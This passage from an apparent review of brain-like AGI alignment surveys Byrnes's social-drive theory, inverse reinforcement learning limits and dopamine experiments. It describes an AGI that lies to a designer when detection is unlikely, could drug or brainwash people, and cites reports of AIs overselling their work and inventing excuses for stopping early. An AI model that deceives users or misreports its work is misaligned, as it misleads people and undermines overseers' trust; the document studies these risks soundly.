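*Social drives 2* (2025) explains how a wish for approval could grow into a conscience. Someone who does something their friends admire gets a small reward just from imagining that they can see it. Byrnes guesses that a typical person does this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the pleasant feeling is what we call pride. Over the years, people come to think of their admired motives as their real selves and of the others as mere urges. The same drive leads people to flatter, dodge blame and claim credit.

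A reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but not why they started punishing those who break them, since punishing a liar shows that the punisher values honesty only if people already associate anger with values. Byrnes answered that ordinary quarrels could teach this association. If Alice wants pizza and Beth is about to win others over to sushi, Alice gets angry, and onlookers learn that people get angry at those who oppose what they value. Carol can then impress a friend who values honesty by getting angry at a liar.

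That answer relies on Alice coming to see Beth as an enemy, and Byrnes wants to leave the drives towards enemies out of an AGI. Such an AGI might therefore follow norms without the usual human urge to defend them.

Other theorists think people have a separate psychological system for norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this system as a set of mechanisms for detecting local rules, following them and punishing people who break them. If that is right, an AGI with only Byrnes's two drives would lack some of what makes humans follow rules.

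### An agent tempted to lie

Suppose Nadia has spent two years designing a pump and asks an AGI what it thinks. The AGI has found a flaw that will ruin the design. It can tell her about the flaw or praise the pump. The scores below are invented and cover only the next few days.

Praise would please Nadia and the truth would hurt her, so Sympathy Reward gives 4 to praise and −4 to the truth. She would also think better of an AGI that praised her, so her approval adds 3 for praise and subtracts 2 for the truth. If she caught the AGI lying, her disapproval would subtract 20, which we multiply by *p*, the probability that she finds out. The AGI may also take pride in its honesty, which adds 5 for telling the truth and subtracts 5 for lying, whether or not anyone finds out.

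| Drives | Score for praise | Score for the truth | What the AGI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy alone | 4 | −4 | Lies |
| Approval, without pride in honesty | 3 − 20*p* | −2 | Lies if *p* is below 25% |
| Approval, with pride in honesty | −2 − 20*p* | 3 | Tells the truth |
| Sympathy and approval, with pride | 2 − 20*p* | −1 | Lies if *p* is below 15% |

Adding sympathy to an honest agent makes it lie whenever it is unlikely to be caught. If the weight on pride were raised from 5 to more than 6.5, an agent with both sympathy and pride would tell the truth even when nobody could ever discover a lie. Designers therefore need to know which drives to include and how strong they are relative to each other.

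If the sympathetic agent looked further ahead, it could become more honest, since the pump's failure will hurt Nadia more than criticism would. But it could also hide the failure from her or drug her to keep her cheerful.

Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct, rather than fearing discovery. The shame comes even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he's right. This is one man's introspection, but it gives some reason to treat pride as more than a calculation of risk.

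### Who counts as a person

An AGI whose sympathy excluded humans would care about them as little as most humans care about bacteria, while one whose sympathy extended too far might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks engineers could build adequate detectors for human faces and speech with ordinary machine learning. He would tune them to respond only to people, and expects that animals would then fare as well as people want them to. This would give animals little protection where treating them well is expensive.

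Good detectors would determine only whom or what an AGI sympathizes with at first. People's concern for bees changes when they read an essay or when their friends start to care, and people also shut out those who are suffering because sympathy is unpleasant. An AGI with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive to decide that someone didn't deserve sympathy.

### Good conduct when nobody can object

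A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could devise lies that nobody would detect, so in Nadia's case *p* would fall to zero. Byrnes presents this problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that the wish for approval keeps people honest only because others can catch and shame them. An AGI that wanted admiration and had enough power could brainwash people into adoring it.

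The optimist points out that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or of a cartoon character. Nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character, so the optimist argues that this kind of pride does not lead to a hunger for power. The pessimist replies that people do become unstable or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed sane and humble. But Lee did not have absolute power, and a single politician can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

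Byrnes has also explained why people often follow norms even when no one is watching. A secret misdeed resembles earlier ones that were found out, so it feels bad, just as a spider can frighten someone who knows it is sealed in a box. That feeling could fade in a machine that kept learning and was never caught. Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

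### Whether goals crowd out pride

Sympathy gives an AGI a goal for how the world should turn out, while pride makes it care about how it acts along the way. Byrnes's pessimist worries that the goal will eventually override the concern for conduct. For example, an AGI that wanted as much pleasure as possible but also respected society's norms could gradually change those norms until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist answers that an AGI proud of its conduct would notice this pattern and disapprove of it.

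Byrnes also argues that an AGI with extremely strong Sympathy Reward would pursue pleasure ruthlessly, while an extremely weak reward would have no effect. He infers that some strength in between would make the AGI care without overwhelming its other motives, but admits that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows what that strength is. The right strength may also change as the machine becomes more capable, because a small preference for pleasure matters more in an agent that can rebuild society.

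A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* argued that an AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want the same, but an AI that objects only to committing murder itself may build a successor without that objection. Similarly, someone who finds insects disgusting may be happy for somebody else to pick them up. Byrnes replied that a person who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend, and that this sense of responsibility might extend to successors, though he was not sure it would survive close philosophical examination.

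### Values that drift

Brain-like AGI would keep learning while in use, so its motives could change after its designers had tested them. Suppose the designers install a system that labels actions as honest or dishonest, and the AGI learns to feel good about honest actions and bad about dishonest ones. If the system keeps labeling actions, the AGI will eventually enter situations, such as those created by its own inventions, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If the labeling stops, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned from the labels no longer means the same thing.

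Designers face a similar choice over whether to permanently fix particular values, such as the AGI's belief that torture is bad. Fixing them prevents moral growth and may make the AGI brittle, but if the values can change, designers can't predict what the AGI will want later. Byrnes leans towards letting values keep changing, because human societies already work this way and the AGI could use foresight to protect the values it cares about.

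That last hope requires the AGI to start with good values and to recognize when it is about to lose them. One reader suggested an AGI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead before it accepts the first. It could then reject a harmless-looking change that would eventually lead it to approve of torture.

### The truth-seeking nerd

Byrnes's tentative plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, think about how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, and tell people its conclusions, whether or not they liked them. He calls this his favourite plan, but also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

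Byrnes describes two ways that people come to be proud of things, and the plan relies on one of them. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine, which is the "person-first" pathway. Or he might start by loving the taste, then come to admire other wine lovers and enjoy being like them, which is the "desire-first" pathway.

The person-first pathway is risky for an AGI because seeming honest earns as much approval as being honest and is probably easier to learn. Byrnes would therefore start with a desire unrelated to other people. He would make the AGI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and hope that it came to admire clear thinkers and take pride in sharing the truth. He believes he became scrupulously honest this way himself.

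The weakest part of the plan is the step from enjoying understanding to telling others the truth, since a fraudster can dislike being confused and still deceive people. Byrnes thinks the link comes from some "cross-talk" between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, but he has not worked out the details and admits that the scheme looks convoluted. He also still wants the AGI to care somewhat about real people's approval, so he would need to balance its desire for approval against its love of truth.

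Even a truthful AGI might fail to help. The *Notes* assume that one team already has a ruthless brain-like AGI, that other teams are months or a year or two behind, and that only drastic action could stop one of those teams from releasing a dangerous superintelligence. People might not believe an AGI that told them this, and an AGI persuasive enough to convince them could also convince them of something false.

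Byrnes considers other motives and likes them less:

- **Solving one engineering problem.** He can't think of a self-contained problem whose solution would protect the world.
- **Acting alone to protect the world.** This would be effective, but any flaw in the AGI's values would shape the entire future.
- **Helping people with whatever they are doing.** He expects such an assistant to become a flatterer, because most people don't think it is kind to keep pressing a disagreement.

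His preference depends heavily on his assumption that there is an emergency. If people had more time, they could test advice before acting on it, and a helpful assistant would look much better.

### Why a good childhood would not be enough

Byrnes thinks raising an AGI among kind people wouldn't make it kind unless it had the right drives, because seeing what people do doesn't by itself make anyone want to do it. Someone with no social drives who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream. They will join it if they want ice cream, but not to be like Ahmed. Similarly, an AGI without social drives could learn exactly how kind people behave and use that knowledge to manipulate them.

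Rewarding good behaviour during upbringing does not solve this. If kindness is rewarded in 95% of situations, a child with social drives may come to value kindness for itself, but Byrnes expects an agent without them to learn to recognize the other 5%. Similarly, he says that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care end up teaching them to fake empathy better.

He also doubts that childhood explains much of the difference between adults within one culture, mainly because of twin studies and other heritability research. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he suggests that people try many ways of behaving throughout life and settle on those that suit their innate dispositions. By analogy, an AGI would eventually abandon habits from its upbringing that its reward function did not support.

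The evidence on heritability gives the argument only limited support, because it compares people who all had human upbringings and shows little about how the same drives would develop in a machine that grew up without a body and at many times human speed. Byrnes accepts that culture matters and that identical drives could produce different behaviour in an AGI. His argument is strongest against relying on upbringing alone, and it gives designers no reason to neglect upbringing once they have given a machine good drives.

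### Why he discounts well-behaved language models

Many people doubt that AGI would be ruthless by default, because today's LLMs mostly seem decent. Byrnes agreed in 2025 that they mostly were, and explained that LLMs learn to write by imitation, so they acquire human habits, including kindness, without needing any desire to imitate. People, in his view, imitate only when they want to, so they copy those they admire and avoid copying those they despise.

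He illustrates the importance of imitation with made-up probabilities that an LLM will produce a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on human preferences and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. Training on text multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷ and the later stages together multiply it by 300, so by this measure imitation contributes nearly all of the ability. But a user would notice the rise from 0.1% to 30% most, and a short RL phase could still change an LLM's goals.

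*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes a similar point by comparing an LLM to a market in which traders bet on its next words. Early training bankrupts traders whose predictions don't resemble human writing. Later training moves money among the surviving traders. It can make a helpful character dominant, but it mostly selects from characters the model already contains.

Byrnes concludes that decent LLMs are not evidence that an AGI built on RL would be decent. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he says that expecting the two to be alike because both are AI is like expecting LLMs to resemble a simple search algorithm for the same reason. He also expects LLMs to behave worse as developers rely more on RL, which selects for whatever behavior succeeds. In July 2026 he still held that LLMs relied mainly on imitation.

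They may already behave worse than his argument assumes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work and invent excuses for stopping early, based mainly on experience with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These observations fit his prediction about RL, but they come from one user's unusually demanding tasks and can't show that RL caused the faults.

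### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed shard theory, agree with Byrnes that rewards during life shape values, but Pope draws a more hopeful conclusion from the theory. In this theory, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and values build up as many separate tendencies, or "shards", that become active in particular situations. When someone eats ice cream, innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and the person becomes more inclined to seek ice cream again. Someone who never tastes it doesn't develop that craving, even if their innate circuits would have rewarded it.

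Pope infers that designers can prevent many bad values by not rewarding bad actions, though he grants that this isn't easy. He also thinks brains and modern AI learn in much the same way, mostly by prediction, with some RL. If so, the good behaviour of LLMs is some evidence about how brain-like machines would behave.

The main weakness in Pope's comparison is the assumption that a brain's predictions turn directly into behaviour. Byrnes denies this, though he can accept that brains learn mostly by prediction. A brain-like AGI could predict kind behaviour perfectly without wanting to be kind. Pope's advice also depends on somebody recognizing a bad action when it happens, which is difficult if the agent has learned to hide it.

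But the contrast may become less sharp in practice. A researcher whose views Byrnes had summarized in *Foom & Doom 2* replied that engineers who return to planning agents like MuZero will probably use LLMs as components. Methods for overseeing today's models could then still be useful. Such a machine would have learned from human text as well as from reward, so Byrnes's argument about pure RL would only partly apply. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked whether a machine could become inventive without becoming ruthless by imitating the process by which humans invent things.

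### Learning values from a culture

Another reader questioned whether people imitate only because they want to, since infants seem to learn that hidden objects still exist without being rewarded for it. The reader cited Cecilia Heyes's theory of "cognitive gadgets", which holds that people acquire many ways of thinking from their culture, and suggested that people might absorb kindness the same way.

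Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks act as if hidden objects still exist, even if they have never met another animal. He also argued that no culture's kindness comes from its members never having thought of being cruel. People repeatedly choose between kindness and cruelty, he said, and something has to make kindness attractive. The reader largely conceded, but still wondered whether culture shapes the starting conditions from which social drives develop.

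Cultural and reward-based explanations of human norms can both be right. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that since early in human history, people have passed on norms by rewarding each other with approval and punishing each other with disapproval. If so, culture would supply the norms, and something like Approval Reward would make people care about them. An AGI with this drive would still need to be around people with good norms.

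### Between the optimists and the pessimists

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) caricatures the views of people who work on LLMs and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, and objects to both. By "egregious misalignment" he means an AI that pursues its goals with no concern for whether people live or die. He expects this from brain-like AGI unless someone invents a way to prevent it, but he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that someone will.

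One reason for Byrnes's hope is that he draws a different lesson from evolution. Evolution could shape human behaviour only through innate drives, which then shaped people's desires during their lives. AGI designers would write the drives themselves, so they would have one fewer step to get wrong. Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about its conduct as well as about outcomes, as humans do, and still be capable enough to stop a rival from taking over. Both reasons for hope depend on a reward function that nobody has written yet.

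## Theoretical limits on reading values from behaviour or brain signals

If nobody can write a good reward function by hand, a machine might work one out by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave methods for doing this when the agent behaves optimally, and described all the reward functions that would make a given way of behaving optimal. The main difficulty is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A trivial example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a function that gives zero reward for everything, which fits whatever anyone does because it makes all behaviour equally good.

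### One choice, many rewards

The robot in the earlier example could go right to a weak charger worth 4 points or left to a good one worth 10, which it reached on the third step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it goes left. An observer who knows the discount factor and the weak charger's value can conclude only that the good charger is worth more than about 4.9 points. If the observer doesn't know the weak charger's value either, they can conclude even less.

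An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its values than one that never does, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that if an agent chooses partly at random but favours better options, an observer can recover its rewards by seeing it act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Suppose the robot's odds of going left are e raised to the left route's value minus the right's, and that nothing else earns points. The difference is 8.1 − 4 = 4.1, so it goes left about 60 times for each time it goes right. Chargers worth 20 and 12.1 would produce the same odds, since 0.81 × 20 − 12.1 is also 4.1. But if the discount factor drops to 0.5, the difference becomes 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 for the first pair and 5 − 12.1 = −7.1 for the second. For each time it went left, the robot would go right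 about 4 or 5 times with the first pair and about 1,200 times with the second.

People do face many different environments, which helps. But the calculation works only because the observer knows the exact rule that turns the robot's values into choices, and nobody knows that rule for people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which reward functions remain possible under several popular models of behaviour, and how wrong each model can be before the inference fails. It concludes that eliminating these problems is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

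### When the observer doesn't know how rational people are

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points to one of two trays and gets the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A program that modelled the children as rational would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

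To avoid this mistake, the program has to infer how the child chooses as well as what the child wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The planner outputs a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

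Suppose Mira always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| How Mira chooses | Her reward for tea | Her reward for coffee | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: she picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rationally: she picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferently: she takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A helpful machine would bring Mira tea on the first account and coffee on the second, and on the third it would have no reason to bring either. Watching her choose among more drinks doesn't help, because each account can be extended to fit whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This holds even if the observer can perfectly predict what Mira would do in every situation. They also draw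 on an earlier result about corrupted rewards: whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that fits the behaviour on which the machine's shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

Having the machine prefer simple explanations doesn't rule out an anti-rational Mira, absurd as that idea seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Suppose the shortest program for everything Mira does takes a million bits. Any planner and reward function that together reproduce her behaviour need about that many bits or more. The indifferent account needs her behaviour plus a reward of zero, which adds almost nothing. The anti-rational account needs the rational one plus two minus signs. A preference for short programs therefore doesn't separate R from −R, and it favours the view that Mira wants nothing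 at all.

The sensible account is probably longer than these. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from how they go wrong has to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree, both across cultures and within them, about what counts as going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer, but this is open to doubt. A commenter on Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* pointed out that hockey teams switch ends between periods. The game is much easier to describe if we separate what a team is trying to do from how it plays, because then only the target changes when the teams switch.

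The commenter may be right that a short description of people would include what they want. That would count against the account in which people are indifferent to every outcome, but behaviour would still look the same if both a person's goals and their way of choosing actions were reversed. A hockey team that wanted to lose and always picked the worst way to do so would play exactly like a team that wanted to win and always picked the best way.

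Yet people constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which don't come from observation alone. These cover which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what people want.

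### Looking inside the head

Brain data might make some of these assumptions unnecessary. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he is betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win his money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

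Someone who could read Alice's mind like a program might see which of two programs it was. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. But the reader would have to know which part of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

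*Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent: what it does, how its parts connect, and what each part is for. A complete wiring diagram of a brain would provide only the second. Armstrong thinks that learning what each part is for requires further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that red faces and shouting are signs of anger. A commenter asked what would happen if "preferences" were just a useful way for onlookers to describe the agent, and no part of it corresponded to them.

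Byrnes's theory, if correct, would provide some labels. Suppose neuroscientists found that the brain strengthens whatever plans come before a certain innate signal. That signal would be a reward in the sense used in reinforcement learning. It would be a perverse use of words to say that the signal marks what Mira hates and that her brain learns to seek what she hates. Finding the signal would be progress over studying behaviour alone, but it would leave open whether Mira values what her brain learns to seek.

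Comparing brains with artificial networks is a less direct way to find out what a brain is trained to do, and it runs into the same ambiguity. Patrick Mineault and colleagues report an example in their survey, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). A network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts, although the listeners clearly weren't translating from German. The survey suggests more discriminating tests and a wider range of models, but concludes that current methods can't identify the brain's objectives.

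### Starting from the emotions of mammals

A machine could also start with some assumptions about human values. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divide these values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each system has a rough location in the older parts of the brain. The machine would first assume that people have these systems, then refine its picture by observing people.

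With a better starting point, the machine needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. Sarma and Hay imagine a domestic robot that knows the family pet is nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves it. Assuming from the start that mammals form attachments would help the robot. They also suspect that many conflicts of values are actually conflicts between positions. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian for the noodles, both may be happy with Thai.

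A starting assumption can separate R from −R, but the answer then comes entirely from that assumption. Suppose a mother runs to her crying baby. On one account, she wants the baby to be safe and acts rationally, and on the other, she wants the baby to come to harm and acts anti-rationally. If knowledge of mammals makes the first account 99 times as likely as the second, and both predict that she will run to the baby, then watching her do it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 99 to 1. A lifetime of further observation would not change them. Relying on the assumption is fine if the biology is right.

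The list of mammalian emotions seems useful for ruling out absurd readings of human behaviour, but it helps much less with harder cases. It includes rage as well as care, and it doesn't specify how much weight a machine should give to a person's rage, or whether it should help the person act on it. Sarma and Hay don't claim that mammalian values are the same as human values, and they acknowledge that they have left out the controversies within neuroscience. They expect the machine to learn the cultural part of human values, where most of the disputed questions lie, by studying literature, films and the internet.

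### Values as feelings attached to concepts

Sotala tries to define what a machine should look for, and thinks that preferences, understood simply as what people choose, are a poor definition of values. They don't account for an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it, and they don't explain how people extend their values to new situations. For example, American law once held that landowners owned everything above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine given only the old preference, without the reasons behind it, couldn't have predicted the change.

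Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that these concepts come to feel good or bad in themselves. The feeling would encode at least part of the brain's value function. To learn a person's values, a machine would find out what rewards them, map their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible futures. When it was unsure about a future, it would estimate how rewarding life there would be and what the person would come to value as a result. It would also check whether the person, judging by their present values, would approve of its actions, which is meant to stop it from rewiring them to be easily pleased.

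One difficulty is that animals and people can want something without liking it, or like it without wanting it. Sotala focuses on liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. That choice is reasonable, but he based it on intuition, not on brain recordings, and he calls it a preliminary conjecture. It is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a value learner needs.

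Sotala also admits that his account doesn't fully explain people who act against their own higher aims, and that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. Conflicts within a person are another problem. Following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, he notes that abortion may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus and right when their attention shifts to the woman. A brain scan could be accurate at both moments and still not reveal what the person thinks about abortion. Sotala proposes that the machine predict how the person would resolve the conflict through reflection, but he acknowledges that the result may depend on the order in which they consider the questions.

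### Would a life full of reward be a good life?

People value things in many ways: they make choices, hold beliefs about what is good, take pleasure in things, and have innate dispositions to treat some experiences as rewards. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin asks which of these a machine should learn. He judges each measure by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

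The innate reward function does better on this test than one might expect. It probably rewards food and some kinds of social contact and punishes injury and illness. A highly rewarded life would then contain little physical suffering and, if high social rewards require real friends, good relationships. Some researchers also think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding, in which case such a life would include knowledge and achievement too.

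Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the agent from outside, but a brain produces its own reward signals. One way of separating the agent from its environment makes the true agent a small part of the brain, and electrical stimulation could then give it a perfect life. Most people wouldn't want this. Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward, and if they are the same, a life of pleasant experiences simulated by a machine would also count as good.

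A person may not have a single reward function. Butlin notes that the brain seems to use several systems for learning values, and that each might have its own reward function. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that the rewards of each drive change with age, social setting and the state of the body, since water is rewarding only to someone who is thirsty. Inferring a person's reward function would therefore require knowing how these signals combine and at what stage of life to measure them.

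### Means that look like ends

Even a single, stable signal could mislead a machine that confused reward with value. Once the animal in the temporal-difference example had learned that the tone meant juice, the whole error signal occurred at the tone. A machine that took that signal for the reward would conclude that the animal wanted to hear the tone.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how harmful such confusion can be. Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she prefers the taste, or because she cares about her health despite disliking vegetables. A common method of learning rewards from choices ignores the second possibility, so it assigns reward to things that people value only as means.

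Suppose a person waits about 100 steps for an opportunity, takes one unpleasant step that loses 1 point, gains 20 points on the next step, and then has to wait again. This cycle yields 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a machine has learned that the unpleasant step is worth 1 point instead of −1. It calculates that the cycle yields about 0.21 per step, while staying on the unpleasant step forever yields 1. The machine therefore keeps the person there, losing a point at every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that slightly confusing means with ends is enough to cause this when the wait is long and the final reward is large. Their proof covers only this simple example, though they expect similar failures elsewhere.

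These limits matter for plans to train AI on brain recordings. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording several brain regions involved in valuation at once, and argues that the signals could reveal far more than the ratings people now give to AI answers. It lists as an advantage that some of these signals arise automatically. Automatic signals may be harder to fake, but they can still misrepresent what a person values, as an addict's craving can. And if the regions respond to expected rewards as well as present ones, a machine trained on them could mistake things people want only as a means for things they value in themselves.

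### Reward as evidence

People can also turn down rewards they know they would get. For example, someone may refuse to try heroin because they expect to enjoy it. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that what a planning agent wants can differ from its reward, even when the designers built the planning in. His theory can explain the refusal, since the person's learned values already count against becoming an addict. But it doesn't determine whether a machine that serves this person should respect those values or the drug's reward.

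In his 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposed that the brain uses reward signals as evidence about something else, which he calls basic value, much as it uses signals from the retina as evidence about distance. On this view, a person who stimulated their own reward circuits would be creating misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and could discount it. Other information can also change what people want. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less before taking a bite.

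This view fits how people think about their own drives better than the idea that reward is the goal. It also makes brain data harder to use, because a machine would have to detect when the evidence was misleading. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds basic value if the signal is right on average. But if basic value were healthy eating and the signal responded to sugar, learning would never find it. He defines basic value by its role in motivating people, so even a perfect measurement of it would show what a mind aims at, but not whether that aim is good.

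### What would make brain data decisive

Researchers could work out what a person values from brain data if they knew which signals act as rewards, how the brain combines them, and how people get from rewards to choices. They would need to understand that last step well enough to tell a mistake from a preference. Experiments could establish all of this in principle, but they could not determine whether wanting, liking or considered judgement should count when the three disagree, so somebody would still have to decide.

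Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't fill these gaps. The proposal to record valuation regions is a plan for collecting data, and it acknowledges that little research has used such higher-level signals to train machines. The theory of reward as evidence states a condition under which the signals would be trustworthy but doesn't show that human brains meet it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) comes closest to a method. It argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine could infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. If this is right, the machine would need to observe far less behaviour. But it would have to assume that people's values mostly fit together, and those of the addict and the person torn over abortion don't.

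The missing decision may be easier in practice than in theory. Almost everyone would agree that the three-year-old wanted five treats, and designers could give a machine thousands of such judgements. A language model trained on human writing can already predict many of them. The designers would still be choosing to trust what people say about each other, but that assumes much less than a complete theory of human value does. Brain data could then help in specific cases of doubt, such as whether someone enjoys a habit or merely can't stop.

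Engineers who copy human drives don't need to read anyone's values from behaviour or brain signals, since the machine would form its own values. They still have to decide which drives are worth copying. Byrnes, for example, leaves out the drive to take pleasure in an enemy's pain. He doesn't base that choice on the brain, since the brain has that drive too if his theory is right.

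## Animal experiments on reward and social behaviour

Byrnes's theory depends on innate circuits that give an animal its motives. Researchers can test for such circuits by turning chosen cells on or off and watching what the animal does. Most recent experiments use optogenetics, in which a virus or an added gene makes one type of neuron sensitive to light. Light from an optical fibre in the brain then switches those neurons on or off.

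### Dopamine and surprise

Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into the striatum and the frontal cortex. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares recordings of these neurons in monkeys with the temporal-difference rule. In one task, a monkey touched a lever when a small light came on and then got a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they almost stopped firing at the moment the juice was due. These responses match the errors of 1, 0 and −1 in the earlier example of the tone and the juice. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded, and they responded the same way to apple as to juice.

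Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (2012), Kim, Baratta and colleagues used light to trigger bursts in mice's dopamine neurons as brief as those that follow a natural reward, about a fifth of a second. These bursts were enough to make the mice repeat an action. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes another experiment, in which some mice kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons even when they also got a shock to the feet.

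In the 1997 account, every dopamine neuron compares the reward with the same average expectation. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested an idea from AI, where programs that learn the whole range of possible rewards can do twice as well as those that learn only the average. Suppose a cue leads to either nothing or 10 drops of juice, with equal chances. A neuron that gives good and bad surprises equal weight settles on an expectation of 5 drops. An optimistic neuron, which gives good surprises three times as much weight, settles on 7.5, because a good surprise of 2.5 drops then counts as much as a bad one of 7.5. A pessimistic neuron, which gives bad surprises three times as much weight, settles on 2.5. A reward of 5 drops is therefore worse than expected for the optimistic neuron and better than expected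 for the pessimistic one.

Dabney and colleagues found both optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons in mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When they got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired faster than normal and 10 fired more slowly. In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Ten of 31 neurons responded to the 50% smell optimistically and nine pessimistically, whereas chance would produce about three such neurons in total. The pattern also appeared within the mouse that provided the most neurons, though most of the mice provided too few to analyse separately. A machine that recorded only a few dopamine neurons could therefore overestimate or underestimate how good an outcome was for the animal.

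### Challenges to the prediction-error account

Under the standard temporal-difference rule, an animal learns a little from each pairing of a cue with a reward, so more pairings should produce more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of 19 thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. One group waited a minute between trials and the other ten minutes. The first group took an average of 94 trials to start licking in response to the tone, not counting two mice that never learned, and the second took 8.8. Both needed about the same total training time, so leaving out nine-tenths of the pairings did not slow learning. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after fewer trials in the second group, 3.6 against 36.

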